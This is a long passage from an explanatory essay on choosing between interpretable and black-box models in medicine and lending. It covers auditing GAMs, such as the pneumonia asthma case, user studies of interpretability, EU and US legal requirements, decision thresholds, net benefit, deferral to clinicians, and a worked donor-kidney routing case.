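The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatics. But they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one coefficient from negative to zero or positive.

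Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They fitted a GAM with a curve for each variable and ten terms for pairs of variables. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before removing or redrawing the two terms.

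The GAM had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, describes the GAM as equal to the best of the 1990s networks. The case is good evidence that reading a model can prevent harm. It doesn't show how much accuracy one should give up to be able to read a model, because the researchers, who did give up accuracy in the 1990s, no longer had to by 2015.

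### Reading and correcting an interpretable model

An auditor starts by reading every term. For a GAM, this means looking at each curve along with its error bars and the number of patients at each value. The curve's height is in log-odds, so she has to convert it to get a patient's risk. In the pneumonia data, 10.9% of patients died. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, which would raise a risk of 10.9% to at least about 25%.

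The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough to read one by one. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients rather than trying to read every term. This helps a doctor understand those three predictions, but a harmful term that affects other patients could easily go unnoticed.

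Krishnamoorthy measures the work of reading a model by counting its conditions. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 variables, an EBM had 12,593 conditions and XGBoost had 1,478, because every small step in an EBM's curve counts as a condition. But a single prediction used fewer conditions in an EBM, with an average of 29 across twelve datasets, compared with 279 in XGBoost. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that these counts do not measure difficulty. A person can take in a curve with 300 small steps at a glance, but not 300 branches spread over many trees.

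Next, the auditor compares each term with what experts know. She should write down the shape she expects before she looks at the plot, because people can find a reason for almost any curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale et al., 2022) describes a physician examining a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model predicted a higher risk at a body temperature of 96°F than at 95°F, and the physician knew of no physiological reason for this.

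Some surprising patterns turn out to be correct. In the same model, the risk was lowest for patients who took about five fewer breaths a minute than the official normal value. This made sense to the physician, because healthy adults usually breathe at the low end of the official range.

The auditor then traces each remaining surprise to its source in the data. A surprise can come from treatment, as with asthma, or from the way staff record measurements. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

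Small samples can also produce strange shapes. The predicted risk of death dropped for patients over 100, but there were few of them, and the error bars were wide enough to be consistent with a flat line. A jump at age 86 was harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of this sample. Refitting the model to other data could test the second explanation.

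Once the auditor knows the likely cause, she can correct the term. In an invented example, a patient's log-odds are −2.1 without the asthma term, which gives a predicted risk of 11%. The asthma term lowers the log-odds by 0.6 and the predicted risk to 6%. If the hospital admits only patients above 8%, it sends this patient home. Setting the term to zero returns the predicted risk to 11%, so the hospital admits the patient.

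Setting the asthma term to zero leaves the other curves unchanged, so the auditor needs to check whether the terms for related variables, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, already contain part of asthma's effect. If she instead deletes the variable and refits the model, those terms can absorb the effect, and she has to read their curves again.

Neither method gives the true risk for asthmatics, because the data do not show how many of them would have died without intensive care. Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to edit a GAM fitted to the same pneumonia data. They gave asthmatics an average risk and called this edit conservative because the true risk may be higher.

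The right edit also depends on which mistakes are worse. For sepsis, the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The model's predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, which were rare and sometimes measurement errors, so the physician raised the risk there. For children who were breathing faster than normal, Wang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which changed the curve as little as possible while ensuring that predicted risk never fell as breathing rate increased. A straight line would have been simpler, but it would have erased a plateau that includes many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

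After each edit, the auditor tests the model again, both overall and for the people whose predictions changed. When Wang and colleagues removed the drop in risk after age 100, the edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. The affected patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

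These measurements can reveal an edit's side effects but can't show whether the edit was right. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC on the old data, because the asthmatics in those data did survive more often. An auditor who accepted only edits that raise the AUC would therefore leave the most dangerous term in place.

Auditors can also disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Five thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert.

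One participant worried that such a tool lets anyone add whatever relationship they want. Wang and colleagues' software logs every edit with a time and a reason, and lets users undo it. A second auditor can then review the first one's decisions, although the log does not prevent bad edits. The same procedure works for written rules, such as the 113 in the donor kidney study.

### Auditing a black box

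An auditor who cannot read a model can still test how it behaves. To look for the asthma problem in the neural networks, she could have taken a few thousand patient records, changed asthma from "no" to "yes", and checked whether the predicted risk fell. She could have repeated this for each of the 46 variables, and would probably have found similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Hidden patterns in single variables are therefore a weaker reason to reject a black box than it seems from the pneumonia case.

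The fear is more justified for combinations of variables. Forty-six variables form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a neural network may use any of them. The GAM contains ten pairs and no larger groups, so an auditor can tell when she has checked every combination it uses.

An auditor can also compare error rates between groups, such as men and women or patients from different hospitals, as easily for a black box as for a GAM. Rudin and colleagues argue that it is much harder to determine whether a black box is biased. They seem right about finding the cause of a difference in error rates, but not about measuring the difference. Comparing error rates would not have revealed the asthma problem in either kind of model, because the predictions for asthmatics matched what had happened to them.

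Explanations such as SHAP values have imperfect fidelity, but they can suggest which faults to test for directly.

Documentation can reveal things that no test of the model can. If the hospitals had documented that asthmatics went straight to intensive care, anyone planning to use the data would have been warned. Bektaş and Gönen want developers of medical models to document limitations, share their code and settings, and test on data from other institutions. But testing elsewhere would not have helped with asthma if the other hospitals treated asthmatics the same way.

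The inputs need checking as well. COMPAS can require more than 130 variables, and Rudin and colleagues note that typing errors in them can affect the score. A prisoner who knows that a scoring system uses only his age and number of earlier offences can check both inputs himself.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, audited a black-box model that reads clinical notes. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on medical text, to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations at one hospital, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. Although the researchers had removed notes written too close to discharge, SHAP showed that the model still relied on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". A note containing "likely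 home tomorrow" reveals the doctors' plan, so a model can predict the outcome from it without learning anything about the patient's recovery.

Cho and colleagues masked words in the training notes if they had large SHAP values and were on a list of terms related to discharge. They then retrained the model and tested it on unaltered notes.

| Measure | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
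| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges that the model found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The model ranked patients slightly less well, as one would expect if it had relied partly on the doctors' plans. The Brier score still improved, which suggests that the probabilities were better calibrated. But temperature scaling might have improved calibration as much without any audit, and Cho and colleagues did not report a recalibrated version of the original model. They also did not try masking random words, so they cannot rule out that masking any words would have made the model's predictions less confident.

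The audit could find only words on the list, whereas the pneumonia researchers found a rule they had not been looking for. The language model may also have been unnecessary. A logistic regression using coded hospital records instead of notes had an AUC of 0.91 and a Brier score of 0.061, both better than the language model's scores before or after the audit.

### Do people notice the mistakes of a readable model?

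A readable model is safer only if its readers notice what is wrong with it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested a more basic ability, whether people can follow a model's calculation at all. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each participant followed written instructions to work out the yes-or-no output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, and then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly.

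| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. Participants did best with the tree, but about a third still made at least one mistake. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation. With all three models, people took longer when there were more operations. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose only for trees, perhaps because the other two models covered a narrower range of sizes, or because some participants never understood the task. The variables had names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't use subject knowledge to spot an implausible answer.

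The most awkward result for supporters of readable models comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others didn't, but both groups got the same predictions. People who saw the coefficients of a model with few variables were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

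This result concerns people who use a model one case at a time. An auditor reads the model once, with plenty of time and knowledge of the subject, and doesn't have to decide a case at the same time. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule this way, not by checking predictions for individual patients. The apartment experiments are therefore weak evidence against audits, but stronger evidence against relying on a busy doctor to catch a model's mistakes just because she can see its coefficients.

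Newer studies of people using models have mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts looking for defective products found 77.7% of the defects if they received explanations along with the AI's quality scores, compared with 66.4% for those who saw only the scores. The system was still a black box, so this benefit did not require an interpretable model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecasting bicycle demand had a slightly lower average error if they saw a readable model's curves (108.75, against 115.90 for the others), but the difference was not statistically significant.

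Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), participants judged whether a model had correctly translated questions into database queries. Detailed explanations appeared to persuade some participants that wrong translations were right. Participants given less information were more cautious about accepting the model's answers.

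Two studies tested how people respond to visible errors in concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants changed the concepts more often when the model was inaccurate, so they were responding to its mistakes. But noticing a mistake can also lead people to a wrong answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases where a model classified a photograph correctly but got some of the concepts wrong. In one of two conditions, each wrong concept multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by 0.72. For example, one wrong concept would lower the share of correct answers from 80% to 74%. In the other condition, wrong concepts made almost no difference. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong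 concepts.

Rudin and colleagues think interpretability lets people decide whether to trust a model, but they accept that it does not create trust. The user studies show that people often make this decision badly. None of these studies tests whether experts with enough time find more faults in a GAM than in a black box they can only query, which an organisation choosing between the two needs to know.

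An organisation could test this itself by training copies of both models on data with planted faults, such as a reversed medicine effect or wrongly recorded ages. One team would read the GAM and another would test the black box, neither knowing which faults had been planted. If the first team found eight of ten faults and the second found three, the organisation could weigh that measured benefit against the accuracy gap. If both found eight, the case for the interpretable model would be much weaker.

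### What the law requires

A legal requirement can settle the choice between two models if one of them can't meet it. The main European and American rules on automated credit decisions and other high-stakes uses require explanations, documentation or testing, but not an interpretable model.

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients and some police assessments of whether a person will reoffend. The developer of such a system must provide technical documentation, keep automatic logs, state how accurate the system is, and make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and override it. A deep network can meet these requirements if its developer can explain its outputs well enough, but the Act does not define how much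 explanation is enough.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A hospital or bank that chooses a model now will probably still be using it when the duties begin.

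For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an AI system significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty covers the individual decision and does not require the organisation to publish the whole model.

European data protection law already contains a similar right. In 2019, lawyers still disagreed about whether it amounted to a right to an explanation, as Slack and colleagues noted. The EU Court of Justice answered much of the question in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually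 produced the result, in a form an ordinary person could understand.

The ruling does not automatically favour interpretable models. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, so a bank could not comply by sending a customer 50 curves from a GAM. But the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can calculate this exactly for a black box, without a surrogate, by running the model again with, say, €300 more monthly income. If an agency claims that its formula is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

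The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require American lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. These reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, so telling an applicant only that her score was too low isn't enough. A GAM or scoring system gives the exact contribution of each factor, but the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The regulation's official commentary allows the lender to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just passed. These two methods can give different reasons for the same rejection.

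A lender using a black-box model also has to choose an explanation method, and SHAP and LIME may rank the factors differently. This makes it harder to show that the reasons the lender gives are the true ones, but the law doesn't prohibit trying.

The duty to give reasons also changes how lenders build interpretable models. Two of the data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed had to remove counterintuitive patterns because customers would not understand the resulting reasons. One described rejected applicants who phone wanting an immediate explanation. For example, a curve that lowers the scores of people with very little debt may be accurate, but the lender would have to give some applicants "too little debt" as a reason.

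American bank regulators have relied on guidance rather than a specific law on models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have every important model checked by competent people independent of its developers. These reviewers were to examine whether the model's design made sense and compare its predictions with outcomes, and they needed enough influence to get it changed. Regulators can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank needs to check which version applies.

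The 2011 guidance covered models that banks buy from outside suppliers, who may refuse to reveal how the models work. It accepted that a bank might then have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, and on comparing the model with others. A bank could therefore use a black box, but it had to run the additional tests, and its reviewers had to be able to defend the model without seeing how it worked.

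## Weighing the lost accuracy against the gains

A hospital that has measured the accuracy gap between two models, tested their probabilities and audited both still has to decide whether the gap is too large. Researchers often express the downside of interpretability as lost accuracy. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) look for the most accurate model at each permitted level of complexity. Their curve shows how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model, but not how much harm the extra mistakes do, which varies by task. In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) point out that even a marginal improvement can significantly affect profits in lending.

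### From probabilities to decisions

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the basic rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a patient has a probability p of being ill. A missed case costs C_FN, a false alarm costs C_FP, and correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the patient untreated then costs p × C_FN on average, and treating her costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Treatment is cheaper if

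p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2.

These harms can be of any kind, and only their ratio affects the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery above a risk of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour they operate on. But when clinicians from different countries discussed the threshold, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5% a missed malignant tumour counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary operation, and at 40% only 1.5 times as much. Two hospitals could therefore reasonably choose different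 models given the same test results.

Plain accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, which is right only if the threshold is 50%. The table gives invented results for two models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| Model | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 94% | 180 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 92% | 140 |

Model B is two points less accurate than Model A, but its errors cost less in total, as they would whenever a missed case costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. If A is a black box and B is a GAM, a team that compared only accuracy would mistake this gain for a loss. However, A's errors may cost more only because its developers left its threshold at 0.5. A fair comparison uses a threshold of 0.2 for both models.

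### Net benefit and decision curves

*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of mistake in one number. If p_t is the threshold and N is the number of patients,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

The last factor is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed case, here 0.25. Model A has a net benefit of 0.06 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.055, and Model B has 0.08 − 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.065. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one more ill patient per 100 with no extra false alarms. Multiplying it by 1,000 patients and a cost of 4 per missed case gives 40, the difference shown in the table.

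People rarely know exactly how harmful each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls these harms impossible to measure in most applications. A *decision curve* makes this less of a problem by plotting the net benefit at every reasonable threshold. It usually includes lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, since a model that does worse than either is useless. In the example, treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 and treating everybody has one of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125. The people choosing between two models need to agree on the harms only if the curves cross, because otherwise one model has the higher net benefit over the whole range.

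*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide which men need a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers. For someone with a threshold below 2% or 3%, giving every man a biopsy would be slightly better.

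Net benefit can also account for the burden of using a model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting one divided by that number from the net benefit. Suppose a black-box model has a net benefit of 0.065 but needs an unpleasant scan that the doctor would give to at most 100 patients to find one case. Subtracting 1/100 lowers its net benefit to 0.055, so a scoring system with a net benefit of 0.060 that needs only age and blood pressure would be the better choice.

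### When calibration matters more than discrimination

Net benefit depends on both discrimination and calibration, so a model with a higher AUC can lead to worse decisions. Suppose again that a missed case does 4 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. A black box assigns a risk of 0.10 to each of 1,000 patients, 25% of whom are ill. Because 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.2, the hospital treats none of them and misses 250 cases, which does 1,000 units of harm. Treating them all would have produced 750 false alarms and 750 units of harm, so the black box's poor calibration added 250 units.

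A small tree correctly estimates these patients' risk at 0.25, so the hospital treats them. The tree is worse at separating other patients and causes 100 extra false alarms among them, but its net advantage is still 150.

| Model | Cost for the 1,000 patients | Extra cost elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small tree | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| Black box after recalibration | 750 | 0 | 750 |

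In the last row, the hospital recalibrates the black box so that 0.10 becomes 0.25, and the black box is now ahead of the tree by 100. The hospital should therefore recalibrate both models before it compares their costs. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* follows this order, calibrating its best model before calculating net benefit.

Calibration errors matter only if they move patients across the treatment threshold. If 15% of the 1,000 patients had been ill, the black box's estimate would still have been wrong, but leaving them untreated would have been the right decision.

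### Passing hard cases to a person

An interval around a probability affects decisions less directly. If a patient's risk averages 0.3 over the plausible values, treating her has the lower expected loss whether the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.32 or from 0.05 to 0.60. The interval becomes useful if the hospital can also defer the case.

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a machine should decline to decide. Chow's rule is to defer if the best immediate decision has a higher expected cost than deferral. If every mistake costs 1 and deferral costs d, this means deferring whenever the most likely answer has a probability below 1 − d. With costs of 4 and 1, the hospital should defer if

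the smaller of 4p and 1 − p is greater than d.

If d is 0.3, it defers patients with a risk between 0.075 and 0.70. If d is above 0.8, it never defers, because the average loss from an immediate decision peaks at 0.8, at the threshold of 0.2.

The rule needs good probabilities. The network that was 99.995% confident about a patient whose age a clerk had mistyped as 150 would never have deferred him, so a hospital also needs a check for unusual inputs. The value of d also varies between patients, because it includes the doctor's time and the expected loss from her mistakes. She may do much better than the model on an unusual patient whom she can examine, but no better on one whose outcome is nearly unpredictable from anything anyone can measure. A wide confidence interval can help identify the unusual patient even if both have a predicted risk of 0.3.

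An analyst can check how well a model chooses which cases to defer by sorting the test cases from most to least certain. She then plots how the error rate among the cases the model decides changes with the share of cases it decides. Many papers call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval. The table gives invented error rates for 1,000 cases, counting all mistakes equally for simplicity.

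| Share decided by the model | Black box's error rate | Interpretable model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 6% |

Almost any model looks better if it can skip the hardest cases. A supplier could therefore advertise that the interpretable model is wrong only 6% of the time, compared with 15% for the black box, even though the black box makes fewer mistakes when both models defer the same share of cases.

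The comparison also has to include mistakes on deferred cases. Suppose each model decides 600 cases and a doctor gets 20% of the other 400 wrong. The interpretable model and the doctor together make 36 + 80 = 116 mistakes, while the black box and the doctor make 30 + 80 = 110. Both combinations do better than the black box alone, which makes 150, but at ten minutes per case each takes 67 hours of the doctor's time. If she gets 30% of the deferred cases wrong, the totals rise to 156 and 150, so neither combination does better than the black box alone. The hospital has to measure her error rate on the cases it would actually defer, because these are probably harder than average.

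The doctor might do better with a model she can read. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if it works well with the people who use it. In the example, if seeing the interpretable model's reasons lowered her error rate on deferred cases even from 20% to 18%, she and the model would make 108 mistakes together, two fewer than with the black box. But seeing the reasons could also raise her error rate, just as people who saw a model's coefficients became worse at noticing its mistakes about apartment prices.

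### A break-even rule for auditability

An audit is worth paying for if it prevents enough harm. A simple rule is to accept the less accurate model if

N × c < q × H × g,

where

- N is the number of decisions,
- c is the added cost per decision from lower accuracy,
- q is the chance that the model contains a serious hidden fault,
- H is the harm that the fault would do, and
- g is how much more likely auditors are to find the fault in the interpretable model than in the black box.

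In this invented example, a hospital expects to make 50,000 decisions, and the interpretable model adds 0.01 units of harm to each, where one unit is the harm from a false alarm. The total loss is 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 units. There is a 10% chance of a serious fault that would do 20,000 units of harm, and auditors are 40 percentage points more likely to find it in the interpretable model. The expected gain is 0.1 × 20,000 × 0.4 = 800 units, so the hospital should accept the loss.

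The hospital knows roughly how many decisions it makes and can estimate c from test cases once it has agreed on how much weight to give each of the two kinds of mistake. It should include c even if the difference between the models is not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues make this point with two bus routes that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. Somebody in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference could be due to chance.

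The other three quantities are rarely measured. Records of faults in earlier models could help estimate q, but they leave out faults that nobody found. Measuring g would take an experiment like the earlier one with planted faults. It may therefore be easier to work out the value at which the decision would change. In this example, g would have to be above 0.25, and doctors and data scientists can at least discuss whether that is plausible.

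The harm H depends on how long the fault would last. A fault that does 0.4 units of harm per decision and is never noticed would do 20,000 units over 50,000 decisions. If routine monitoring exposed it after 10,000 decisions, the harm would be 4,000 and the expected gain from auditability only 160, so the hospital should choose the black box. Closer monitoring of outcomes can therefore weaken the case for an interpretable model.

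The rule also assumes that both models are equally likely to contain the fault, that auditors who find it can repair it, and that both audits cost the same. The first assumption is reasonable when the fault comes from the data, as with the asthmatics. The second is more likely to hold for the interpretable model, because changing one term of a GAM is easier than removing a pattern from a neural network.

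Total harm doesn't show how the harm is distributed among patients. The 500 units of lost accuracy might be spread across all the patients, with little harm to each, while a hidden fault could do most of its harm to asthmatics. Someone who considers concentrated harm worse can give it more weight, but the formula doesn't determine how much.

### Should accuracy come first in medicine?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, accuracy and reliability matter more than explanations. In Fazelpour's summary, London also thinks that other methods, such as checking that a model is accurate on varied datasets, can achieve many of the goals people have for interpretability. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it was effective.

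In terms of the break-even rule, London argues that c is large in medicine because mistakes can kill patients, and that g is small because testing can find the important faults. The first claim is convincing when the accuracy gap is large. The second depends on which tests are run, since checking the pneumonia model at other hospitals might not have revealed the asthma problem. A defender of London could reply that the model was right about who died under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who should get that care. A careful trial of the actual decision might have shown this, but the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, before any patient was harmed.

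*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" by noting that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. A model helps only if doctors use it. Suppose a black box would prevent 100 mistakes a year if doctors always used it, and an interpretable model would prevent 80. If doctors use the black box for only 60% of patients and the interpretable model for 90%, the black box prevents about 60 mistakes and the interpretable model about 72. This argument depends on evidence about what doctors actually do, and interpretability does not always increase trust. Fazelpour cites a study in which people trusted predictions less after learning that they came from a simple decision tree.

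In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that whether to give up accuracy for interpretability depends on the medical task. For diagnosis, such as detecting irregular heart rhythms, they put accuracy first and want regulators to rely more on clinical trials than on explanations. But if a model decides who gets scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is less accurate. Patients could then know in advance how the hospital makes these decisions, and Babic and colleagues accept the lost accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure.

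Patients are entitled to a rule they can check and challenge, which is a good reason to want a readable one, but a less accurate rule harms other patients. If there are 100 machines and the less accurate model assigns three of them to the wrong people, three patients who needed them more go without. Better calibration can't make up for this, because the hospital gives machines to the patients with the highest scores until it runs out, so only the ranking matters. A more accurate black box is likely to rank patients better. Anyone who accepts the loss should therefore do so because of patients' right to check and challenge the rule, and should tell patients roughly how many people the loss will affect.

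### Is there really a trade-off?

Some researchers question whether an organisation gains anything in exchange for the lost accuracy. Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two areas of public policy and found that black boxes could be as easy to understand as interpretable models. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, discuss this study and others that found little benefit from interpretable models, including one in which interpretable models made people overconfident. They advise caution because the participants were typically not experts, had no proper incentives and had never used the models before. People might learn to handle the extra information over several months of use. The studies also measure what users understand, whereas g depends on what auditors find.

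Fazelpour doubts that a less accurate model must lead to worse decisions, partly because the recorded outcome may not be what the organisation cares about. For example, a health programme used spending on care as a measure of patients' need. Spending was a particularly unreliable measure for Black patients, partly because of injustice. A black box that predicted spending more accurately might not have been better at finding the people who needed care, so the measured accuracy gap could have been misleading.

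Another reason is that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy but make it worse on cases where doctors had learned to rely on it. Doctors may then make better decisions with a slightly less accurate update that behaves more like the old model. Fazelpour is right that these effects belong in the comparison, but they don't always favour the interpretable model. Grote and Buchholz are also cautious about whether enough evidence shows that people and interpretable models together outperform more accurate black boxes.

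Grote and Buchholz argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability can be resolved once people specify the model's field and purpose. They note that nobody has proved this trade-off exists, whereas some conflicts between definitions of fairness have been proved. In some cases, such as predicting new arrests from age and criminal history, a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. In others, one goal clearly matters more. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins, is useful mainly because it is accurate, and scientists can test its predictions in experiments.

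Their solution works well for these examples, but less well for a hospital with a small accuracy gap between its models and a modest chance of finding a serious fault. Grote and Buchholz claim that in certain settings people can make the choice without moral judgements. The hospital could specify its patients, the treatment and the purpose of the model in detail and still not know whether a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm or nineteen times. In the invented comparison of 1,000 patients, Model A does less harm overall than Model B if a missed case is less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and more harm if it is more than twice as bad. The hospital could not learn which ratio is right by further testing.

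## A worked case: routing donor kidneys

Pollack and colleagues applied almost every step of this procedure to the decision of whether to offer a donor kidney to patients in waiting-list order. National rules rank the compatible patients for each kidney, mainly by how long they have waited. A local organ procurement organisation works down the list until a hospital accepts the kidney for one of its patients, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime. If the organisation expects many refusals, it can place the kidney *out of sequence* by offering it directly to a hospital that is likely to use it. This may save the kidney, but patients higher on the list lose their turn.

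### The threshold and the accuracy gap

The models estimate p, the probability that a hospital accepts the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. Pollack and colleagues chose 100 because about 90% of the kidneys that were eventually placed had been placed by then. Of the kidneys still unplaced after the first 100 patients, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys.

They count 1 unit of harm if a kidney stays on the list and none of the first 100 patients gets it, and 0.5 units if it bypasses the list needlessly. If p is the probability that one of those patients would get the kidney, the expected harm is 1 − p for keeping it on the list and 0.5p for placing it out of sequence. It should therefore stay on the list if p is above 2/3 and be placed out of sequence if p is below 2/3. A kidney with a 60% chance is placed out of sequence, although one of the first 100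 patients would probably have received it.

The weight of 0.5 is a moral judgement, and the people who lose their turn may disagree with it. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, studied 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, the median time on dialysis was 2.7 years for those who got the out-of-sequence kidney and 4.7 years for those who got the in-sequence one. Out-of-sequence recipients were also more likely to have private insurance. Someone who thinks a needless bypass is as bad as a failed placement would use a weight of 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/2.

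The data cover 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. Pollack and colleagues split them by donor, so two kidneys from the same person are never divided between the training and test data. Of the 21,574 test kidneys, 65.5% went to one of the first 100 patients. In the table, KDPI is the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a standard score from 0% to 100%, where higher values mean a worse kidney. Isotonic regression corrected the probabilities of all five models.

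| Model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| KDPI alone | 0.739 | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.165 |
| Single tree | 0.788 | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost | 0.815 | 0.131 |

The tree is only 2.7 points less accurate than XGBoost, but its average cost is 15% higher. Another interpretable model might have done better than the tree. Pollack and colleagues did not try a GAM, and they gave the logistic regression just five variables, while the tree could use the full donor record.

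### Which kidneys the rules decide

The system combines two readable models, the tree and the 80 rules selected from the random forest. Each rule has a 99% Wilson interval for its acceptance rate, calculated from kidneys not used to choose the rule. Unlike the tree's rules, the forest rules can overlap. If a kidney matches several forest rules, its interval runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound of those rules' intervals. If it matches none, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

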